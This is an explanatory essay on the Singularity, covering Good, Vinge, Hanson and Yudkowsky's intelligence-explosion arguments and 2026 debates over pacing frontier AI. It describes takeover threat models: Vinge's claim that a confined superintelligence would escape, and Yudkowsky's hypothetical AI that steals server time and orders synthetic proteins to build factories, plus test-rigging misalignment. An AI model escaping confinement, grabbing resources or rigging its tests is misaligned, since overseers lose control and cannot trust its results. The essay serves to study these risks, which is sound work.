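# The Singularity and the future of intelligence in the Universe: runaway machine intelligence, its spread through space and its danger to life on Earth

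## What is the Singularity, and why is it linked to the future of the Universe?

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than any human take over technological progress, and older ways of forecasting the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced this sense of the word in print in 1983 and popularized it with an essay in 1993. Most writers on the subject have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. In their scenario, machines become able to design better machines, which design better ones still, and people fall behind. Some writers expect the resulting minds to travel to other stars and eventually to other galaxies, and some fear that they would destroy life on Earth.

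The worry predates the term "Singularity". In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing believed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Turing in the Second World War, supplied the reasoning behind most later versions of the Singularity. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) proposed using a good enough machine to design a better one, and predicted an "explosion" at that point. Good (1962) then suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more.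 Its builders would then teach the machine how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
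2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who repeat the passage often leave out the proviso. The proviso is odd because it requires the machine to be willing to explain to people how to control it. Good did not assume that they would know how.

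Good was nevertheless an optimist in 1965. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date does not affect his inference. In a biographical note from 1998, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

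Step 4 does not follow directly from step 3, because one better machine is not an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed it, it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. That successor is an even better designer, so the step repeats.

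That gives a rising sequence, but the steps could be any size. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) never exceeds 20 points. Every machine is more intelligent than the last, yet there is no intelligence explosion. The argument therefore needs a further premise about how large the gains are and how quickly they shrink, and much of the later dispute is about that premise.

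Chalmers also restated the argument as three premises, so that opponents can see which claims they can deny. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow within decades, and the third is that AI far more intelligent than that will follow within further decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, so a critic who thinks "intelligence" is a loose name for a bundle of unrelated skills can reject that assumption.

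### Von Neumann's earlier remark

The word "singularity" was used in this discussion before Good's paper, but with a different meaning. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In it he recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, although later writers have printed it as von Neumann's own words.

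In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it takes almost every possible value. A point where a function just grows to infinity is a different kind of singularity, called a pole. It is unclear whether either man meant "essential singularity" in this technical sense, but it fits a future that nobody can foresee better than it fits runaway growth.

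Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* gives a better idea of what worried him. He argued that for two centuries, faster technology had mostly let people do things over larger areas rather than in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. This expansion was reaching the limits of the Earth's size. Nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate would affect the whole globe, while each government still ruled only part of it. The computers in the essay carry out millions of "regulated, preplanned actions" a second, but they don't design anything.

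Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the Singularity. In his 1955 essay, von Neumann treated human reaction times as a fixed limit that everything else had to work around, but in Good's argument machines replace the humans, so reaction times are no longer fixed.

### Three ideas that share the name

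Later writers gave "the Singularity" so many meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

*Accelerating technology.* Technology helps people build better technology, so change speeds up along smooth and roughly predictable curves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of a popular book on the Singularity, Kurzweil (2005) described a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In Kurzweil's models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century brings about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives roughly the same figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Kurzweil dates the Singularity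 to 2045, according to an entry on the forum LessWrong.

Vinge saw the Singularity as a limit to prediction. He argued that you can't know what a more intelligent mind would do unless you are that intelligent yourself, so you can't predict the future after such a mind arrives. In a January 1983 article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he compared the transition to a black hole and complained that it already made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write.

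The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea and the view Yudkowsky himself holds. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology produces greater intelligence, that intelligence can produce better technology in turn. In the strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Yudkowsky showed this using forecasts that extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099. Anyone who extends the trend past the arrival of superhuman AI claims to foresee what the prediction-limit school calls unforeseeable. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over, which the explosion school denies.

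A person can hold any one of the three views without the other two. An engineer who has charted the price of computing for forty years might expect the trend to continue and use it to date future inventions, so she sees no limit to prediction. She expects no explosion, because in her experience each generation of chips takes more design work than the last. A novelist might think that technology has slowed since the 1970s and that minds get progressively harder to improve, but that a single mind brighter than ours would do things nobody could foresee. A programmer might agree about the slowdown, but expect an explosion once software can rewrite itself and feel sure how it would end, just as a weak chess player can't predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can safely predict that it will win. Good, a little like the programmer, predicted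 that intelligent machines would cause unemployment and, by ending disease, overpopulation.

"Singularity" has a separate meaning in mathematics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) uses the term "finite-time singularity" for a property of a growth equation whose quantity passes every finite level before a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real machine to follow such a curve all the way. Kurzweil's exponential curves have no such singularity, because they get very steep but their growth rate stays finite.

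The confusion persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders now use the word for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. That is close to Kurzweil's meaning and to what von Neumann and Ulam discussed. Someone could believe in such a turning point and still doubt that Good's explosion will ever happen.

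### Superintelligence, self-improvement and misalignment

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A machine that can only play chess does not count, even if it beats everyone. Chalmers defined a superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He judged intelligence purely by behaviour, which leaves open whether such a system would be conscious.

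Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to improve AI, repeated from one generation to the next. Ord uses the term broadly, whether humans still do nearly all the work or AI does everything, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between AI's improvements to software, to chip designs and to chip production. Software improvements probably come first and have the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

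A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, though it need not be hostile. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to rig them. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Self-improvement makes misalignment more dangerous because, as Ord observes, a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.

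### The scale of the Universe

Von Neumann's crisis came from running out of room on one planet. People connect the Singularity with the future of the Universe mainly because there is so much room beyond Earth. Kurzweil, for example, expects intelligence to spread outward from Earth after the Singularity.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the Sun emits as much energy in one second as people use in about 600,000 years. Earth receives only one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest escapes into space.

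The Sun is one of 100 billion to 400 billion stars in our Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across. (A light-year is the distance light travels in a year.) The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away. A craft moving at one per cent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach that star, far longer than a human life. It could cross the whole Galaxy in about ten million years, which is less than a thousandth of the Universe's age of 13.8 billion years.

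Other galaxies are harder to reach because space itself is expanding. The distance to a galaxy grows faster the farther away it is, by about 70 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light-years. At around 14 billion light-years, the distance grows at the speed of light. This does not break the rule that nothing can move through space faster than light, because the growth comes from the stretching of the space between us and the galaxy.

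In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the Universe is speeding up. If it were slowing down enough, a traveller could eventually reach even very distant galaxies. Because it is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away. We can see galaxies that are now some 46 billion light-years away because their light set out when they were far closer. The reachable Universe, meaning the part of space that a craft leaving now could ever reach, is therefore at most about 5 per cent of the visible Universe by volume. The share is smaller for a slower craft, and it shrinks the longer anyone waits to leave.

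### Four claims in a chain

The full Singularity scenario rests on four claims: machines begin to improve themselves, this improvement accelerates out of control, the resulting minds spread through space to other galaxies, and life on Earth is at risk.

Each link can fail separately. People might forbid self-improving machines, or a war might end the research. If the machines improve themselves, the gains might shrink with each generation, as in the series that never gets past 20 points. A superintelligence might find that travel between stars takes too long or too many resources, or it might not want to go. The minds might also turn out to be docile, as Good hoped in 1965.

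Some of these steps could happen without the ones before them. Superintelligence could arrive through slow, steady work rather than a runaway process, and a misaligned superintelligence could endanger life on Earth without ever leaving the planet.

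## What did Vinge argue in 1993, and how has it held up?

Vinge presented his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio in March 1993. It opened with a prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This version circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. *Whole Earth Review* printed another version that winter, which lacks the opening prediction and changes some phrases but makes the same argument.

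### Four routes and a deadline

Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

1. Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
3. The link between people and their computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

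The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge used that trend to predict that the event would happen within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants thought that computer hardware would match the human brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. Some thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and a few suspected that the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years, by 2012, and the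 larger one in about 66 years, by 2058.

Vinge compared human thought with natural selection to explain why progress would then speed up. Natural selection tests a new design through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can imagine a design and reject it if they see that it would fail, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would, in Vinge's view, differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. They could also work on their own successors, as Good had argued, and each generation would then arrive sooner than the last. Developments that people had expected in a million years might come within a century.

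Vinge thought Good had overlooked the most disturbing consequence of such a machine, which was that it would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, and no machine yet surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. His wider window has four years left, though he died in March 2024. But the forecast looks much less eccentric than it did in 1993. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

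### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished between two kinds of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that runs faster, while *strong superhumanity* is a different and deeper kind of mind. To illustrate the gap, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

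Vinge thought even the weak kind would be impossible to confine safely. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such machines and study their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Extra time helps a prisoner only if there is a way out, but a confined machine always has some channel to the outside, because it is useful only when people act on its answers.

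He also doubted that rules built into a machine would work. He thought rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less capable than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous product. He assumed that making a machine safer always makes it less capable. A business might well pay more for a machine it can trust.

Vinge thought that human extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He asked readers to think about the different ways people treat animals. Chickens, for example, are in no danger of extinction, but few people would want to live as they do. A world run by greater minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running a device or serving as a minor part of a larger mind. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite human, but so single-minded that they would be admitted to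 a psychiatric hospital today.

### Improving people instead

Vinge hoped for a while that "intelligence amplification", using computers to extend human minds, would be a safer path. He expected it to be easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human mind. He thought that in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions included tools for artists, chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and direct links to the brain. He wrote that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus.

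By the end of the essay, Vinge was less sure that amplifying human intelligence would be safe. Amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite", since people carry instincts from a long history of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He thought immortality was achievable, but that a mind that never grows would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, while one that does grow might end up with little feeling for the person it used to be.

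His idea was later tested in chess, where tournaments for human-computer teams began in 1998. For some years good teams beat computers playing alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. If the same happens in other work, amplification will be a stage on the way to AI rather than an alternative to it.

### Is what comes afterwards unknowable?

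In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list, according to Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished many of the comments. In earlier conversations, most critics had doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, but the critics in this debate mostly attacked Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable.

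Vinge often used animals to make this point. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Hanson (1998) had already objected to such comparisons, arguing that simple animals fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, so they should be able to grasp at least the outline of a more capable mind. When someone compared us to children puzzling over adults, Hanson replied that children work at this full time and nearly all of them succeed. That reply is weaker than it looks, because children come to understand adults by becoming adults.

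Hanson's best argument uses natural selection and economics. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) explained that biologists can predict the rough outlines of life because creatures compete for scarce resources with little coordination. If our descendants compete in the same way, similar reasoning applies to them. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of superhuman mind, and 999 of them spend most of their resources on poetry. The last kind spends everything on making more of itself and moving outward. Eventually, nearly all the minds at the frontier will be of that kind, and we can predict this without understanding the others' poetry. The prediction fails if the minds coordinate, for instance under a single ruler who forbids this competition.

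The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread outward in a sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also noted that if nothing about the world after the Singularity were predictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that known laws of nature rule some things out, such as faster-than-light signals.

Vinge weakened his claim to say that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and he agreed that nothing need become infinite. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he found Hanson's view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose unconscious machinery gave it extraordinary intuition. He also thought that people should speculate about such minds. Human survival might depend on it, he thought, in a "soft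 takeoff", which he defined in notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) as a transition that takes years.

"Unknowable" therefore does not describe everything after the Singularity. Physics limits what any mind can do, and we can infer something from selection about which minds would become common. But we cannot predict from either what a particular mind would want or invent, which may matter most to the people living next to it.

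Hanson then argued, in a post headed *Singularity*, that the real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that technology could produce something unimaginable in a billion years, whereas Vinge expected it within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

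The first objection shows that growth has causes other than faster thinking, which Vinge could accept. The second is less convincing because those computers did calculations for human researchers, who still chose the problems and had the ideas at their usual pace. Vinge's claim was about machines that also do the researchers' part.

### Does competition make it unavoidable?

Vinge believed that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and feared it. In 1998 he described the scenario that worried him most, in which two countries race to build a military superintelligence and take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours.

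Vinge's argument is strongest against a country or company that stops alone. It is much less clear that rivals could not stop together, and Vinge gave no separate reason why an agreement between them would have to fail.

In 2026 one of the competitors did hold back a little. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*, though the head of the chip maker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

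On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to guard the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months.

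The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, wanted to go much further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Anthropic's rivals, meanwhile, do not have to wait.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing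 would provide an extra year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the 14-day wait, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

So a leading competitor can choose to wait, and investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for it. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. But if the figures from Gould and Bostock are even roughly right, Vinge was correct that it matters little when one company waits alone. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, rejected a full stop for a reason close to Vinge's, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

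Nobody has yet tested a binding agreement between the United States and China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require such an agreement. If China refused, Lifland would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing. In July the same group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, while accepting that people can't prevent it altogether, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). So even people who want a long pause have a plan in case Vinge is right.

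Vinge's claims about competition and unknowability are also hard to reconcile. If rivals can't coordinate well enough to avoid the Singularity, and the minds that follow coordinate no better, Hanson's reasoning about selection applies and we can predict something about those minds. If they can coordinate, they become harder to predict, but we would want to know why we couldn't.

### The signs he told people to watch for

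Vinge also asked what the world would look like if he were wrong. In 1993 he guessed that, in that case, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. People would have excellent sound and video, but no machine would ever wake up. In 1998 he gave a possible reason, though he did not claim it was true. Under what he called Murphy's Counterpoint, the usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold increase in hardware power brought a certain improvement, the next improvement of the same size would need another thousandfold increase.

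His 2007 talk described an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large software projects fail so badly that customers stop buying faster computers and chip makers stop developing them. In this scenario, ageing nerds in retirement homes in 2040 ask what happened to the Singularity. For the longer term, he considered a return to the threat of nuclear war, a long golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, but still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

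The world of December 2026 does not look like the Age of Failed Dreams. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but the cause was heat, and chip makers kept raising performance by putting more processors on each chip. AI has since increased the demand for advanced chips.

Several of the signs that Vinge associated with an approaching Singularity have appeared. In 1998 he said to watch for programmers giving up deterministic methods, and thought that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Neural networks took off in 2012, within that range. Developers train them rather than write out their rules, and often have to study the results by experiment, much as a biologist studies an animal. Vinge expected automation to reach increasingly high-level work, and AI agents can now find and exploit real flaws in software, as one signatory of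 *Pacing the Frontier* pointed out. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace. The fear that machines could improve beyond anyone's control was once mostly a subject for science fiction, but more than a thousand employees of AI companies have now signed a statement about it.

Other signs that Vinge expected have not appeared. Technology has not caused lasting mass unemployment, and Amodei still lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. Vinge also thought that the best research groups would stop running short of skilled people, but they don't seem to have reached that point. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from advancing its models in order to improve safety. That would be little sacrifice if machines could replace them.

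## Why did Yudkowsky expect a sudden intelligence explosion, and who disagreed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky became interested in the Singularity when he found Vinge's *True Names* in a library and read a sentence about a point where extrapolation breaks down. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, in November 1996, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" at the age of seventeen. His announcement of it, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

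In the essay, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could take in all of human knowledge at once, the way we take in a picture. He was not afraid of such minds. In a mailing-list post two weeks later, he argued that a mind able to question all its goals would look for one that needed no further justification. It would discover any objective meaning in human lives and spare us. If our lives have none, he wrote, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether it ground us up for spare atoms.

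*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality at about that time, according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. In late 2002 he realized that his 1997 AI designs, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. Until then, he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, nothing could go wrong with it. According to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues), the institute later aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

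So he changed his mind about whether the event would be good. He still expected it to be fast.

### The uranium pile

The fullest defence of that expectation is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its central question is the return on "cognitive reinvestment". If a mind uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra intelligence does it gain, and is that enough to make a further round possible?

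Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran on 2 December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi's team had stacked bricks of uranium and graphite into a pile. When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom can split and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

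That afternoon the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi had them pull the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, before the team shut the pile down. The value of *k* was 1.0006.

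The reaction grew this slowly because it could grow only as fast as its delayed neutrons arrived. A splitting atom releases most of its neutrons immediately, but about 0.6 per cent come later, when the fragments break down. With the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, *k* was 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

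With *k* at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds of splitting with or without the delay, but each round is about a thousand times shorter without it. So *k* determines whether growth runs away, while people's ability to react depends on how long each round takes. For an AI, rewriting its own software would be something like a prompt neutron, and waiting for a new chip factory would be like a delayed one.

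None of this is evidence about AI. Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy and only wanted to start with a simple process. He also pointed out that uranium bricks don't push the rod back out, whereas an intelligent system may work its way around an obstacle. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would take the pile past the threshold, but nobody has an equivalent theory of minds.

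### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky described three cases, each with an argument and a story about what the world would look like.

In the *intelligence fizzle*, *k* is below 1. The argument in effect applies Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint to self-improvement. An AI that puts in work *w* gets back only something like the logarithm of *w*. If it puts in a million units, it gets back 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. If it then adds those 6 units to its million and tries again, its return rises only to about 6.000003. In the accompanying story, engineers build an AI as able as John von Neumann, but earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and a million such AIs achieve only slightly more than one. Humans remain cheaper to produce than AIs. Faster chips accomplish so little that Intel stops building factories, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

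In *intelligence combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, as one would expect from many clever agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds. On this view, it makes no difference if some of the agents are machines. A single AI is also tiny compared with an economy of seven billion people, so most improvements to AI will come from everyone else's research. Growth speeds up gradually as AI labour becomes cheaper, until the economy doubles every year or every month. The upheaval is unprecedented, but people have some chance to respond.

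In the *intelligence explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could use its gains to expand and speed up its own mind. Yudkowsky imagined a system that rewrites its own code and buys or steals time on many servers. Once intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. What it does next depends on its goals, which the later section on danger to life covers.

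Chalmers had raised the same issue with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In the earlier series that never gets past 20 points, each point gained leads to only half a point more, so its *k* is 0.5. In an example Chalmers gave where the thesis holds, each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years if physics allowed it.

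Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist the argument for an explosion was to deny this thesis. When a journal invited replies to his paper, none of the commentators focused on the thesis, and he admitted that he was mildly disappointed.

### What Yudkowsky offered as evidence

Nobody has watched a mind improve itself, so Yudkowsky had to argue from indirect evidence, mainly human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. If every advance in intelligence had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

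This supports an explosion only if the second advance was at least comparable to the first, if equal periods of time involved equal selection for intelligence, and if engineers face a similar curve. All three assumptions are open to doubt. Fossils show skull size and perhaps throat shape, but not how well our ancestors could think. Yudkowsky accepted that competition among them probably came to depend increasingly on brains, so the later period may have involved much more selection for intelligence per year.

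Yudkowsky replied that a mutation giving its bearer a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, and one with a much smaller advantage will probably vanish. So improvements to the brain must have kept bringing substantial benefits, or they would have stopped. But in natural selection the benefit is more offspring. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer, a trivial gain in thinking can bring a large gain in children, and Yudkowsky conceded that this would weaken his case. He also expected each step to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, since engineers can plan ahead. That may be right, but it does not mean the steps have the same relative difficulty for both. Engineers built machines that play chess better than any human long before they built one that could tidy a kitchen.

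Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and more thinking were not worth much, the brain should shrink and leave the energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so the extra tissue must have been worth the energy it used, and better algorithms must have made it worth more. The same history contradicts the claim that each step up in intelligence needs a hundred times the hardware.

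But Yudkowsky acknowledged that predicting an explosion requires knowing how large the return on bigger brains was, and that we can't work this out from a fourfold increase in brain size over millions of years. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so the return had perhaps flattened out by then. Among living people, brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition might explain part of that.

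Speed looks more promising, because the physical limits are far away. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky estimated that physics allows thought to run at least a million times faster. At a million times the speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. When he was seventeen, he liked a simpler calculation. If computer speeds double every 18 months, and the researchers themselves run on computers, then the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and speeds become infinite after 36 months. By 2013 he no longer thought that faster chips would matter much, and expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms.

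Faster thinking speeds up research only where thinking is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky noticed that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the bottleneck there. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, book every minute on their instruments, so doubling the speed of astronomers' thoughts might only frustrate them. Waiting for experiments could slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself guessed that giving Intel's engineers the computers of 2018 would hardly change their pace, and suggested that chips might double in seventeen months instead of eighteen.

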